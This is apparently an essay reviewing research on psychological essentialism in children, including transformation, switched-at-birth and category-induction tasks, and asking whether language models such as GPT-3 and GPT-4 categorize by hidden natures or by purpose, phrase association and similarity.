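# Do Language Models Reason Like Psychological Essentialists, and Does It Affect How They Generalize?

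## Essentialism in people and what would count as it in a model

Psychological essentialism is the belief that members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are and causes their visible features. Most people think this way about tigers. They believe that a tiger that has lost its stripes is still a tiger, and that a cub that has never hunted will grow up fierce. Many also think this way about groups of people, such as women, castes or races, and psychologists call this social essentialism. The belief matters because it supports generalization. Someone who thinks all girls share an inner nature has a reason to expect the next girl to be like the last one.

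Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also generalize about categories. They may have picked up people's habits of thought about kinds from the human-written text they learned from, or they may reach similar answers through a quite different process. To tell which, we need to be clear about what essentialism is and which of its supposed signs are unique to it.

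Medin and Ortony (1989) named the belief in *Psychological Essentialism*. Psychologists at the time mostly thought of a concept as a cluster of features that its members tend to share, and Medin and Ortony thought this left something out. Whales look like fish, but people who think about it will accept that whales resemble other mammals in some important way that is hard to see, even if they can't say what it is. Medin and Ortony write that people "act as if their concepts contain essence placeholders". People act as if something makes a whale a whale, and leave it to biologists to work out what that is.

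In the review *Childhood Essentialism*, the psychologist Susan Gelman keeps the placeholder at the centre of the definition. People expect whatever fills the placeholder to be internal and to have causal power, but they may have no idea what it is beyond that. Gelman also insists that essentialism is a claim about how people think, not about how the world is. Even for animals the belief is partly wrong, because the members of a species do not all share one identical inner property. For people it can be badly wrong. In one survey, most Americans agreed with the false statement that two people of the same race will always be more alike genetically than two people of different races. The earlier *Why Do We Essentialize?* (Gelman, 2003) describes the belief as both useful and harmful, because it gives people a framework for useful inferences from a category to its members but also encourages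 and justifies stereotypes.

### How psychologists look for it in children

A placeholder has no content that psychologists can observe, so they look for its effects. Gelman compares this to the search for planets around distant stars. Astronomers cannot see these planets through a telescope, so they infer them from the pull of gravity.

The best-known test is Frank Keil's 1989 transformation task. A child hears that doctors shaved off some of a raccoon's fur, dyed the rest black, bleached a white stripe down its back and put a sack of smelly stuff into its body. The child then sees a picture of the result, which looks just like a skunk, and says whether it is a skunk or a raccoon. *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, a JoVE teaching video, describes a version in which two coders score each child's answers from 1 to 3. A 1 means the child says the animal has become a skunk, a 2 means the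 child cannot decide, and a 3 means the child says it is a raccoon whatever it looks like.

Keil's youngest children mostly wavered or judged by appearance, and resistance to the change grew with age. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated the average scores from Keil's graphs at about 1.75 for five-year-olds, 2.5 for seven-year-olds and 2.8 for nine-year-olds. When the doctors turned one man-made thing into another, such as a coffeepot into a bird feeder, the scores stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 at every age. Children treat a coffeepot that now holds birdseed as a bird feeder, and see nothing beneath its surface that would make it still a coffeepot.

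Asplin then ran a stricter version and got a much weaker result. Asplin's interviewer followed a script and did not know the hypotheses, whereas Keil's had known them and been free to challenge a child's answers. On familiar animals and plants, first answers averaged 1.0 for seven-year-olds, 1.35 for ten-year-olds and only 1.6 for adults, so even adults mostly went with the new appearance. Scores rose when the interviewer asked what kind of babies the animal would have (2.27 for adults). Eight of the forty-five participants consistently called the animal by its new name but said it would have babies of the old kind. Scores still increased with age, as Keil had found, but how high they were depended heavily on how the interviewer asked, and the same problem arises for anyone who puts the raccoon story to a language model.

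Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, suspected the opposite problem, that younger children knew more than Keil's task showed, because its pictures were misleading and questions of identity are hard even for philosophers. They left out the surgery and asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine, for example, a dog without its blood and bones, or a dog without its fur. Across seven items, including turtles and pencils, children said that losing the insides changed what the thing was 72 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for losing the outside. They said so only 12 percent of the time when the thing had just been moved, so they were not simply agreeing that any change counts.

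The same researchers devised the switched-at-birth task. In it, children hear about Edith, a cow who is taken soon after birth to a farm full of pigs, is cared for by the pigs, and never sees another cow. They are then asked whether the grown-up Edith will have a straight or curly tail and whether she will say "moo" or "oink". Four-year-olds mostly expected a cow's tail and a moo. About two-thirds of their answers about physical features followed birth, and the share was higher for sounds and habits.

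Children could produce this result simply by having learned that "cow" goes with "moo", and this worry is stronger for language models. Gelman and Wellman checked by asking twelve other children about the same animals as newborns. These children attributed the adult bodily features to the newborns only 40 percent of the time, against 67 percent for the grown animals in the main study. Word association alone should have given about the same figure for both. The check gave much less support for behaviours, which children attributed to the newborns 87 percent of the time. Bodily features such as a straight tail therefore provide better evidence than behaviours such as mooing.

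Such answers may not show any understanding of heredity. In *Like father like son*, Solomon and colleagues concluded from four studies that preschoolers do not understand biological inheritance. A child can have a placeholder notion of essence without that understanding, because they can expect the cow's nature to prevail without any idea of how it gets from cow to calf. Still, the finding is a reason not to infer much biological understanding from a four-year-old's answer about Edith.

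The remaining classic task tests category-based induction, which is extending a new property from one thing to another because they belong to the same category. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested whether children would rely on a shared label or a shared appearance when the two conflicted. An experimenter showed four-year-olds a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked much more like the dolphin than like the tropical fish, and she called the shark a fish. She told the children that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and the dolphin pops above the water to breathe, then asked how the shark breathes.

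Over twenty such sets, the children followed the label 68 percent of the time. Other children, who saw only the last picture and heard nothing about the other two, were right 53 percent of the time, which is about chance, so the first group had not simply known the answers. When the label and appearance pointed to the same answer, children chose it 88 percent of the time. University students, who were asked harder questions about the same pictures, followed the label 86 percent of the time. Children still followed the category 63 percent of the time when the labels differed, as with "rabbit" and "bunny" or "rose" and "flower". Most children did not rely on the label for every kind of property. For properties that depend on what a thing looks like, such as its weight, category choices fell to 49 percent, though four of the twenty children still followed the label.

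### Four beliefs that are easy to confuse

These tasks measure different things, and researchers disagree about how many parts essentialism has. Gelman's 2003 list has six, while other lists in the review have between four and eleven. Gelman more or less combines the results to conclude that children are essentialists by the age of four or five, but a comparison between people and language models needs to treat four beliefs separately.

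Psychologists have counted four beliefs about a category as signs of essentialism. The first is that the category has high inductive potential, meaning that what is true of one member is a good guide to the others, whatever the reason. The second is that its boundary is sharp, so that everything is either in or out. The third is that its features are inborn and fixed, and the fourth is that a single hidden cause explains those features. Only the third and fourth are distinctive of essentialism.

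If you learn that someone is a climber, you can guess that they have strong fingers and rough hands, own a rope, can tie several knots, and take holidays in the mountains. Suppose that 1% of adults own a climbing rope, but 60% of climbers do. Then learning that a stranger climbs raises the probability that they own one from 1% to 60%, and the category has as much inductive potential as many bird species. You can make these guesses without supposing that climbers share an underlying nature. Training explains the fingers, the sport's demands explain the rope, and friends who climb explain the holidays. The category's boundary is vague, since it is unclear whether someone who went to a climbing gym twice is a climber. And a baby born to climbers but raised by sailors will probably learn to sail.

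Someone who essentialized climbers would say that climbing is in the blood, that a child born to climbers but adopted by sailors will be drawn to cliffs, and that a climber who has not touched rock for twenty years is still a climber deep down. This person and a neighbour who thinks climbers are made by practice would give identical answers when asked whether the next climber owns a rope. They would disagree only about birth, change and cause. The shark task, like the rope question, is about the next member of a category. Gelman and Markman tested only natural kinds and noted that they therefore could not say whether children gave natural kinds any special status. A rival account, in which the shared label is just one more point of similarity, can also explain much of the result.

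Sharp boundaries are no better as a test of essentialism. Asplin describes an experiment by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman in which people rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, yet all agreed that it made no sense to ask to what degree 447 was odd. That boundary is sharp, but it comes from a definition that anyone can state. People may also believe in an essence without drawing a sharp boundary. Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, cite Gelman and Hirschfeld's suggestion that people may think being a horse requires some inner quality that real animals have to different degrees.

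Belief in inborn features and belief in a hidden cause can also occur separately. Gelman points out that people essentialize gold, which has no birth and so no inborn potential, and that six- to eight-year-olds who learn that a trait is inborn do not conclude that it cannot change. The core of essentialism is therefore the belief in a single hidden cause, which usually accompanies the belief in inborn and fixed features when people think about living things and other people.

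Hampton and colleagues distinguish the core of essentialism, belief in an essence, from a similar belief they call causal homeostasis, that a kind's features hang together in a web of causes with no one property behind them all. The two beliefs can lead to different answers about a case adapted from the psychologist Lance Rips. A creature that looks and acts like a hummingbird has an accident and mutates until it looks and acts like a bee, but its offspring look and act like hummingbirds. An essentialist should say that it is still a hummingbird, because it has passed on a hummingbird's nature. Someone who thinks in terms of a web of causes can say that enough has changed inside it to make it a bee. Hampton and colleagues found that strict essentialist answers were rare among adults and depended heavily on the task. Most participants went by appearance and behaviour alone when the offspring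 were left out of the story. Even with the offspring included and a direct question about whether the creature had changed kind, essentialist answers were surprisingly uncommon. These findings are hard to reconcile with the strong reading of Keil's results, in which older children and adults routinely look past appearances.

For groups of people, the alternative to an essentialist explanation is usually a structural one, which explains a group's features by its circumstances. *The Cognitive Precursors of Early Developing Essentialist Beliefs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a child who notices that girls wear pink more than boys do. The child may conclude that girls naturally prefer pink, or that people buy more pink things for girls. With either explanation, the child can predict that the next girl will be wearing pink, so the two have the same inductive potential.

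Wang and colleagues told 262 children aged three to five about an invented category, Zarpies, described to some children as animals and to others as people. They asked whether a baby born to a Zarpie mother but raised by another mother would have Zarpie traits, whether a Zarpie could have a trait typical of other groups, and whether a Zarpie acted as it did because it was a Zarpie or because of the situation. They also tested whether children saw the category as an objective division in nature. Because the category was invented, children could not already know the answers. Asking separately about birth, boundaries and causes also lets researchers see which of these beliefs a child holds, which a single essentialism score would not show.

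### How a language model learns, and two senses of "generalize"

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, and at each step they adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the word that actually came next becomes a little more probable. If the model gave that word probability *p*, the adjustment lowers −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. This procedure includes no explicit instruction about kinds or natures, but to predict text about tigers or girls, a model has to capture what writers say about them, including what writers wrongly believe. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions.

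"Generalize" can mean two things here. First, a researcher may write in a prompt that one member of an unfamiliar group has some trait, and ask about another member. The model's weights stay the same, and it draws an inference from the text of the prompt, much as a child does with the shark. Second, a developer may fine-tune a model on a narrow set of examples, such as bad medical advice, and find that its behavior has changed in areas the examples didn't cover. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the generalization shows in what the model does, even if no prompt mentions a category. Evidence about one kind of generalization does not automatically apply to the other. A model might infer from a prompt that all Zarpies are alike by nature, but learn only to give bad medical advice from the medical examples.

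### What a model would have to do

Researchers have to judge a model by its behaviour, as they do four-year-olds. Suppose a researcher makes up a people, the Dravins, who speak very softly and live below a slope where loud noise can set off an avalanche. A Dravin baby grows up with a family in a noisy town on the plain. A model gives essentialist answers if it still expects the child to speak softly, and if it explains the soft voices by what Dravins are like when the avalanches would explain them just as well. A model that expects the child to speak like other children in the town is reasoning structurally, even if it is very confident that the next Dravin on the slope will speak softly.

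One such answer would be weak evidence. The pattern should hold across many invented groups and wordings, since Asplin's script affected Keil's scores. It should also be stronger for groups that the model treats as natural than for categories like climbers, when both have the same inductive potential. Otherwise, the model may only be extending whatever is common. Changing one belief should also change related beliefs, so a model that learns that the soft voices come from the slope should stop treating them as inborn. It would be unfair to expect too much consistency, though, because Gelman reports that children's answers on different essentialism tasks are not always consistent either.

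When fine-tuning changes a model's behavior, the counterpart of a hidden nature would be a character underlying the training examples. To count as essentialist, the model would have to generalize more readily to behavior that fits this character but otherwise has little in common with the examples than to behavior that only resembles them in topic or wording.

Agreement with human answers would establish much less. A model needs no essentialist bias to say that Edith, the baby cow, will moo, since calves do grow up to be cows. The raccoon and baby cow studies have also been in print for over thirty years, so a model may have been trained on them and be repeating their findings. Or it may have learned only the association of "cow" with "moo" that Gelman and Wellman worried about in children, from far more text than any child has heard.

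It is also unclear which people a model should agree with. Gelman's review finds that people across the world broadly essentialize animals but differ a great deal over social groups. Belief in racial essences, for example, rose with age among children in the United States and fell with age among children in Israel. Averages can mislead even within one group. In the study by Rips that Hampton and colleagues re-examined, the average judgment of what the transformed creature was fell near the middle of the scale. Everyone might have been undecided, or some people might have been sure of one answer and some of the other. Hampton and colleagues did find systematic differences between individuals in their own version of the study. A model could therefore reproduce such an average exactly without reasoning like anyone in the sample.

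## The view that models learn essentialist categories from language

The simplest reason to expect essentialism in a language model is that it learned from text written by people who hold essentialist beliefs. *You are what you're for* (Zhang, She and colleagues, 2023) extends this argument to children, who can't observe essences directly and may pick up the belief from how adults talk. This is hard to test on children, because a child who hears about cats also sees and touches them. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Zhang and colleagues mainly studied, learned only from text. If it sorts things by their essential properties more than by their appearance, then text alone is enough to produce that tendency.

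Zhang and colleagues granted that models of the time did badly on many reasoning tasks, but they held that categorizing by essence need not involve any reasoning. A model would only need to have learned, from a vast number of sentences about animals and tools, which properties writers treat as decisive. The conclusion is modest, since language could be enough to produce essentialism even if children acquire it some other way.

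### Purpose as the essence

The argument relies on teleological essentialism, the theory that people fill the essence placeholder with a telos, which is what a thing is for. On this view, a bee is a bee because it is for making honey and pollinating flowers. Rose and Nichols (2019) proposed the theory in *Teleological Essentialism* as an alternative to the usual view that people fill the placeholder, if they fill it at all, with whatever science discovers, such as DNA for tigers or H2O for water. Against the usual view, they cited the psychologist Barbara Malt's finding that people think tea contains more H2O than pool water does (91 percent versus about 82 percent), but call only the pool water "water".

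When Rose and Nichols asked people for the true purpose of bees, 82 percent named honey, pollination or both. They then told other participants about scientists who operate on a bee until it looks like a spider. One group read that the creature still only pollinated flowers and made honey, and the other read that it now only spun webs to catch insects. On a scale from 1 (definitely a bee) to 7 (definitely a spider), the average rating was 2.57 for the honey-maker and 5.73 for the web-spinner. The gap was about as large when the scientists instead replaced the bee's insides with a spider's and left its looks alone (1.97 against 5.00), and when they put a newborn bee in a cage full of spiders for two weeks (1.48 against 4.52).

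Rose and Nichols recognized that people might instead just be checking the creature against a list of each animal's typical features, with honey-making near the top of the list for bees. To rule this out, they asked what would hatch from the altered bee's eggs. When a bee had fertilized the eggs, the average rating was 2.10 if the mother still made honey and 3.41 if she spun webs. Unhatched eggs have no behaviour to check against a list, so Rose and Nichols concluded that people expect a telos to pass from parent to young. This is their best evidence, although 3.41 is still on the bee's side of the scale.

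The theory also extends to man-made things, which the older theory says people don't essentialize. Rose and Nichols (2020) found similar effects of purpose when scientists made a hot plate look like a clock, or magnetite look like coal. In *Teleological essentialism across development*, Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues (2022) found that changing an animal's purpose influenced 40 children aged four to twelve about as much as changing its appearance.

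### GPT-3 on the old studies

Zhang and colleagues first gave the old studies to GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open multilingual model. Besides the work described above, they used switched-at-birth studies by Waxman and colleagues and transformation studies by Barton and Komatsu. They ran each of 129 conditions 50 times on each model and counted an answer as correct if it matched the answer most human participants gave.

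| Human study | Task | GPT-3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Nichols (2019) | transformation | 75% | 48% |
| Rose and Nichols (2019) | nature or nurture | 69% | 48% |
| Rose and Nichols (2020) | transformation | 63% | 59% |
| Rose and Nichols (2020) | nature or nurture | 70% | 65% |
| Gelman and Wellman | transformation | 37% | 75% |
| Gelman and Wellman | nature or nurture | 19% | 40% |
| Keil | transformation | 49% | 42% |
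| Waxman and colleagues | nature or nurture | 7% | 27% |
| Hampton and colleagues | transformation | 91% | 68% |
| Barton and Komatsu | transformation | 72% | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 agreed with people mainly where the story stated what the thing was for or, in Barton and Komatsu's case, what it was made of. They set aside the 91 percent on Hampton's items as a control, because the animal there both looked and acted like a new animal, so it was no surprise that everyone called it one. BLOOM does not fit the pattern, since it did best on Gelman and Wellman's transformation items and got almost nothing right on Barton and Komatsu's. But BLOOM tended to ramble, and when Zhang and colleagues restricted the length of its answers, most of them came out as "unsure", so its scores are weak evidence for or against the pattern.

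The nature-or-nurture rows are a problem for the view. These items test belief in an inborn nature most directly, and GPT-3 agreed with people 69 and 70 percent of the time on one team's items but 19 and 7 percent on the other two. A difference between the stories explains a lot of this gap. Gelman and Wellman describe Edith, a calf raised by pigs, and ask the child to predict her tail and her voice. Rose and Nichols describe a newborn bee among spiders and then say what it does two weeks later, so the reader has nothing to predict and can answer by matching "spun webs" to "spider".

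A model's agreement with people about the bee story may even be evidence against this view. People who read that the caged bee had ended up spinning webs leaned slightly towards calling it a spider. A model that agrees with them is giving more weight to what the creature does than to what it was born as, whereas Gelman and Wellman took the opposite as their sign of essentialism. A teleological essentialist can reply that the creature's purpose is its essence, but this is a different belief from the one that makes people expect a girl to like pink wherever she grows up.

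Zhang and colleagues got these low scores using a version of GPT-3 called text-curie-001, but they used a stronger one, text-davinci-002, for their own experiments. The stronger version might have done better on Edith, but they didn't report trying it. Because the old and new results come from different versions, they can't be read as a single record of what "GPT-3" does.

### Turning chickens into worms

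The new experiments used twelve things: four animals (chicken, cow, worm and bat), four non-living natural things (lightning, cloud, sun and soil) and four man-made ones (bed, microwave, lotion and keychain). Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3 ten times what each was for and took its most common answer as the thing's purpose. They then wrote stories in which scientists try to turn one member of a group into another, and collected five answers to each version.

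In one story, scientists set out to turn a chicken into a worm. Afterwards the animal looks like a chicken, but tests show that it doesn't produce eggs and only helps decompose organic matter. The model has to classify it as a chicken, which fits its looks, or a worm, which fits its purpose. In a second version, the animal looks like a worm but still produces eggs, so the cues conflict the other way round. In the remaining two versions, the cues agree. By comparing all four, Zhang and colleagues could estimate separately how much purpose and looks affected the model's answer.

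Changing a thing's purpose raised the estimated probability that GPT-3 would use its new name by .80, while changing its appearance raised that probability by only .11. For example, the effect would be .80 if GPT-3 said "worm" 10 percent of the time when the thing still produced eggs and 90 percent of the time when it decomposed organic matter. The effect of purpose was largest for man-made things and smallest for non-living natural ones. BLOOM showed the same tendency much more weakly, with an effect of .15 for purpose.

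The second experiment replaced purpose with material, again using GPT-3's own answers. For example, GPT-3 answered that lightning is made of electrons, protons and other charged particles. Material had an effect of .46 and appearance .26. The third experiment stated purpose, material and appearance together. The effect of purpose exceeded that of material by .74 for man-made things, .59 for animals and .07 for non-living natural things. The effect of material exceeded that of appearance by .43 for non-living natural things and .14 for the other two groups.

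These effects are large, and the small figure for clouds and lightning has a parallel in people. Rose and Nichols, in *Explanation by essence*, found that people explain the features of animals mostly by purpose, but those of some non-living kinds, such as lead and oxygen, by underlying causes. Other results fit the theory less well. The three experiments included no people, so they can't show that purpose and looks influence people to the same degree as GPT-3. In the study of children, the two mattered about equally. The .74 figure is for man-made things, where such an effect is the weakest evidence of a belief in hidden natures. Someone who calls an object a microwave because it heats food may be using a plain definition, as Keil's children did when they called a coffeepot full of birdseed a bird feeder.

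### Is purpose only a clue?

In *Against Teleological Essentialism*, the philosopher Eleonore Neufeld (2021) accepts that purpose sways people's judgments, but argues that they use it as evidence of a traditional hidden essence. Just as doctors infer an infection from a fever, people infer bee DNA from honey. If a creature spins webs after surgery, something deep inside it has probably changed, so it is probably a spider. The same reasoning explains why Keil's older children still called the altered animal a raccoon. They knew that doctors had dyed its fur and put in the smelly sack, so the stripe and the smell were no longer evidence of a skunk's nature. According to Neufeld, the scientists in Rose and Nichols's scenario discover the web-spinning by running tests, so people can still take it as evidence.

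That last point is not quite right about the first bee story, in which scientists put something for making webs into the bee's back and train it to eat insects. Participants could easily explain the webs without any change in the bee's nature, yet they still rated the creature 5.73. Neufeld's account fits the caged newborn better, where evidence from birth and behaviour conflict. Ratings in that case spread widely, with a cluster at the midpoint of the scale, as we would expect if people were weighing clues.

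Neufeld proposes varying looks, DNA and purpose one at a time while telling people that the rest stays fixed. People should classify a creature that has a spider's DNA and looks but makes honey as a bee if they treat purpose as the essence, and as a spider if they treat DNA as the essence. In *Are we Teleologically Essentialist?*, Joo and Yousif (2022) replicated Rose and Nichols's main findings and then tested the objection in two further experiments. They side with Neufeld's view that a change of purpose matters because it leads people to infer an internal change.

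Zhang and colleagues reply that their third experiment answers the objection, at least for models. The prompts stated both what the thing was for and what it was made of, so GPT-3 did not have to infer its material from its purpose, and purpose still had more influence on the answers. This is only a partial answer, because what a thing is made of is not what Neufeld means by its essence. Neufeld had already said, when discussing the bee with a spider's organs, that the essence "does not strictly correspond to 'insides'". A chicken and a worm are both made of flesh and water, so knowing that a creature is made of these does not tell us whose DNA it has. None of these experiments tested GPT-3 on the honey-making creature with spider DNA.

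### The pull of a telling phrase

For a language model, an even simpler explanation than Neufeld's is that some phrases appear with one word far more often than with another. Suppose writers say "helps decompose organic matter" a hundred times as often about worms as about chickens. A program choosing between the two words from that phrase alone should favour "worm" by a hundred to one. It needs no concept of a worm's nature, or even its purpose, to do so. If writers describe both animals as made of flesh and water, that description favours neither word.

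This account predicts much of what Zhang and colleagues found. Purpose should have a large advantage over material among animals, which are all made of similar stuff, and little or no advantage among clouds, suns and lightning bolts, whose materials identify them about as well as anything could. The observed figures were .59 for the animals and .07 for the other group. The account also explains why GPT-3 did badly on Edith, since her story contains no phrase that determines the answer.

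It has more difficulty explaining why appearance had so little effect, which Zhang and colleagues found striking. The story includes the phrase "looked like a chicken", and the word "chicken" ought to be the strongest clue. Perhaps GPT-3 had learned that people often write "looked like a chicken" about things that aren't chickens. Even so, it would have learned from text how far to trust appearance, which is part of what Zhang and colleagues claim.

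Proponents of this view reply to the worry that transformation is the classic test, and arguably the best one, so a model that passes it is categorizing by essence. But the test was established with children, who had not read millions of sentences about animals such as worms, and whether it measures the same thing in a model is the point in dispute.

In *Teleology and generics*, Rose, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how strongly different kinds of property indicate a creature's category. They invented four creatures, including Vulpans and Zerps. Each had one behaviour, one biological feature, one social habit and one purpose, such as purifying water. In the story, toxic waste replaced one of a Vulpan's properties with the matching property of a Zerp, and 100 adults rated whether it was now a Vulpan or a Zerp. Swapping the purpose moved ratings most, by 0.40 to 0.93 points more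 than swapping the other kinds of property on a seven-point scale. Because the creatures were invented, participants could not have been relying on a link they had already learned between the name and the purpose.

But participants might have thought of real animals. "Makes honey" suggests a bee, while "has hair" could describe almost any animal. Rose and colleagues checked this with BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that fill in missing words. For each property, they gave the models a sentence like "An animal that makes honey is a ..." and looked at the five most likely completions. The models strongly linked making honey to bees and swimming to fish, but purposes as a group were no more closely tied to particular animals than the other properties were. Making honey also affected participants' judgments no more than purposes that suggested a particular animal less clearly.

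*Teleological properties matter more for categorization*, a longer version by Rose, Zhang and Gerstenberg, makes the check more exact by scoring each property by the entropy of the completions, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one animal. If people's ratings depend on how strongly a phrase points to one animal, low entropy should go with high ratings. The correlations were in that direction, at −.14 for RoBERTa-large, −.51 for BERT-base and a strong −.69 for BERT-large. But when Rose and colleagues put BERT-large's entropy and purpose into one statistical model, purpose still predicted ratings and entropy no longer clearly did. Sixteen properties, only four of them purposes, are too few to settle much, but the result makes it less likely that people's preference for purpose is only word association.

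This study doesn't help settle whether GPT-3 learned essentialist categories from language. It used BERT and RoBERTa as measuring tools, and only people judged the Vulpans. GPT-3 judged chickens and worms, which appeared often in its training text.

The study also provides evidence about which part of language could teach essentialism, a question Zhang and colleagues left open. Many psychologists suspect generic sentences such as "bees are striped", which describe a whole kind at once. Half of the participants read about "Vulpans" in general and half about "this Vulpan", and the wording made no difference when the creature changed. In a later experiment about offspring, generic wording unexpectedly made people slightly less willing to put a creature in the group it mostly resembled. If text does teach essentialism, on this evidence what writers say about purposes may matter more than whether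 they say it generically.

### Mops, and what GPT-3 knew about them

If a model has learned what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, it should also have some grasp of how the thing's properties depend on each other. Musker and Pavlick (2024), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, tested this for mops, pencils and whistles, using stories from an earlier study of people by Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman. In one story, Jane makes an object for wiping up spills by fixing a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick. Later John finds it and presses it against a puddle. Other versions change one element. Jane may not have made the object for that purpose, John may not be trying to wipe anything up, he may handle it wrongly, or the bundle may be made of plastic bags.

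According to the theory behind the stories, Jane's reason for making the object matters mainly because it determines what she makes, so her reason should add little once the reader knows about the cloth and the stick. People's answers broadly fit this. When they rated how appropriate it was to call the object by its usual name on a seven-point scale, a spoiled structure lowered their ratings by an average of 2.7 points across mops, pencils and whistles, while a spoiled history lowered them by only 0.7. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the drops were 2.5 and 0.8. Across all the questions, its answers had a correlation of .92 with people's.

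GPT-3 did worse. The version tested was text-davinci-002, which also gave the earlier answer about chickens and worms. Its ratings correlated with people's at .67 on the seven-point scale. The correlation rose to .81 when Musker and Pavlick asked for yes-or-no answers, but it was between .28 and .50 with five other ways of presenting the stories. On the naming question, GPT-3's answers depended more on what John did with the object than on what it was made of. GPT-3 did pass a simpler second test, which required its ratings to drop more when both Jane's reason and John's aim were spoiled than when only one was.

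It is harder to conclude much from the .80 because the model that relied so heavily on purpose gave no clear sign of knowing how purpose, structure and use fit together in a mop. The mop study also separates what a thing was made for from how it is used. Once people and GPT-4 knew an object's structure, what it was made for had little effect on their judgments. The stories about chickens and microwaves describe what the thing now does, not what anyone made it for, so they are closer to John's wiping in the mop study than to Jane's plan.

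Musker and Pavlick are wary of their own good result for GPT-4. When a model passes a test that supposedly requires an ability it is known to lack, the sensible conclusion is that the test doesn't require that ability. In a more recent example, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside a model that correctly answers questions about people with false beliefs. They found components that track any mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, though they leave open that other components deal specifically with beliefs. A model could similarly pass the raccoon test using mechanisms that aren't specific to reasoning about natures.

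### What a new test would need

This work is old by the field's standards. Text-davinci-002 dates from 2022, and GPT-4 already did much better on mops. A limited search found no repeat of the chicken-and-worm experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. *LECAT* (2026) addresses a related question and is subtitled as a way of measuring how models learn categories from their pretraining data.

Rerunning the old stories on a current model would prove little, because the model would very likely get Edith right and may well have been trained on text about her. The Vulpans would make a better test if birth, material and purpose were varied separately and the story contained no telltale phrase that the model could match to a familiar name.

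Even if a model clearly passed, that would not show what in the text it had learned from. To investigate this, researchers can test a model at different points in its training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) does this with a false-belief task and reports that performance improved during training, which supports the general idea that text can make a model sensitive to things nobody can see. Researchers can also choose the training text themselves, a method that *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) calls controlled rearing, after experiments that control what newborn chicks see. They could train one model on text without any sentences about what animals and objects are for, train a second on text with the same number of other sentences removed, and ask both about the Vulpans. If models learn to treat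 purpose as essential from what writers say about purposes, the first model's answers should depend much less on whether a Vulpan still enables decomposition.

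## The view that models generalize from similarity and shared features

GPT-3 may have called an altered chicken a worm only because the story contained a phrase that writers mostly use about worms. Some psychologists give a related explanation of how young children reason about categories. They propose that children assume things with many known features in common also share unknown ones. Robins and sparrows both have beaks, feathers and nests, so a child who learns that robins have a certain bone would infer that sparrows probably have it too. This inference, like the guess that a climber owns a rope, requires no belief in a hidden nature. A language model that works this way could therefore extend properties within categories without being an essentialist.

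### A label as one more feature

Any such account has to explain why most children went against appearances when Gelman and Markman called the dolphin-like shark a fish. Gelman and Markman thought the children learned from the word what kind of thing the shark was. The psychologists Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher proposed instead that young children treat a word as a feature that two animals can share, like a fin. They called their account SINC, for similarity, induction, naming and categorization.

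Suppose a child counts matching features without considering what makes something a fish. The shark shares six visible features with the dolphin and three with the tropical fish. If the shared word "fish" counts as much as four visible features, the tropical fish is the better match, seven to six, but if the word counts as only two, the dolphin is, six to five. Sloutsky and Fisher think young children give more weight to sounds than to sights, which is why one word can outweigh several visible differences. A mathematical model built on SINC reproduced the pattern of Gelman and Markman's results.

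Two of those results are harder for SINC to explain. Children relied less on the label for properties such as weight, but counting matches gives the same total whatever the property, so SINC would need the importance of each feature to change with the question. Children also followed the category most of the time when the labels were "rabbit" and "bunny", which don't sound alike. *The influence of label co-occurrence and semantic similarity on children's inductive generalization* examines a possible explanation for this second result, that such words occur together so often that one brings the other to mind. A language model will have processed the pair far more often than any child has heard it.

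A better test uses words that don't name a kind. Godwin and Fisher (2015), in *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, showed 160 children aged three to five sets of three pictures, such as a spotted dog, a brown dog and a spotted cow. Some children heard that the dog had "zerb cells" inside and said whether the other dog or the cow had them too. Others heard the same about "the spotted one" and chose between "the brown one" and "the spotted one". A third group heard no labels. If words help by pointing to kinds, "spotted" should make no difference, because it doesn't identify the kind of animal.

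Four-year-olds chose the item of the same kind 55 percent of the time without labels, 80 percent with words like "dog", and only 32 percent with words like "spotted". This is good evidence that a shared word can steer children without telling them about a kind. It isn't conclusive, because an experimenter who keeps mentioning spots also seems to be hinting that spots matter.

Neither side can easily explain the three-year-olds' results. Both expect words like "dog" to help, but the children chose the same kind 60 percent of the time with these words and 59 percent without. In an earlier experiment with no labels, Godwin and Fisher found three-year-olds near chance, although SINC predicts that they should prefer the lookalike. The five-year-olds in that experiment chose the same kind about 80 percent of the time. They did so as often for clocks and cakes as for animals, which needs explaining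 if their choices came from a belief about hidden natures.

### Ziblets and flurps

To avoid the problems that labels cause, Sloutsky, Kloos and Fisher tried to do without them in *When Looks Are Everything* (2007). They taught four- and five-year-olds about two invented kinds of creature. Ziblets have more fingers on their wings than buttons on their bodies, and flurps have more buttons than fingers. In other respects, a ziblet looks as much like a flurp as like another ziblet. The rule compares two numbers, so a child can't follow it by finding one matching part. The children learned the rule and could sort creatures by it. But when they were asked which creature shared a hidden property with another, without any mention of the labels, they picked the one that looked similar.

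Gelman and Waxman replied that the ratio of fingers to buttons gives a child no reason to think ziblets are a real kind of animal. The objection is fair because essentialists expect children to rely on categories they take to be natural, not on every category they can learn. Sloutsky, Deng and colleagues (2015) answer in *Conceptual influences on induction* that nobody had said precisely what was missing, and that adults used the rule easily. They also point to Badger and Shapiro, who repeated the experiment with more plausible animals and children aged three to nine. Reliance on the category still grew gradually, and most children had switched to it only by age seven.

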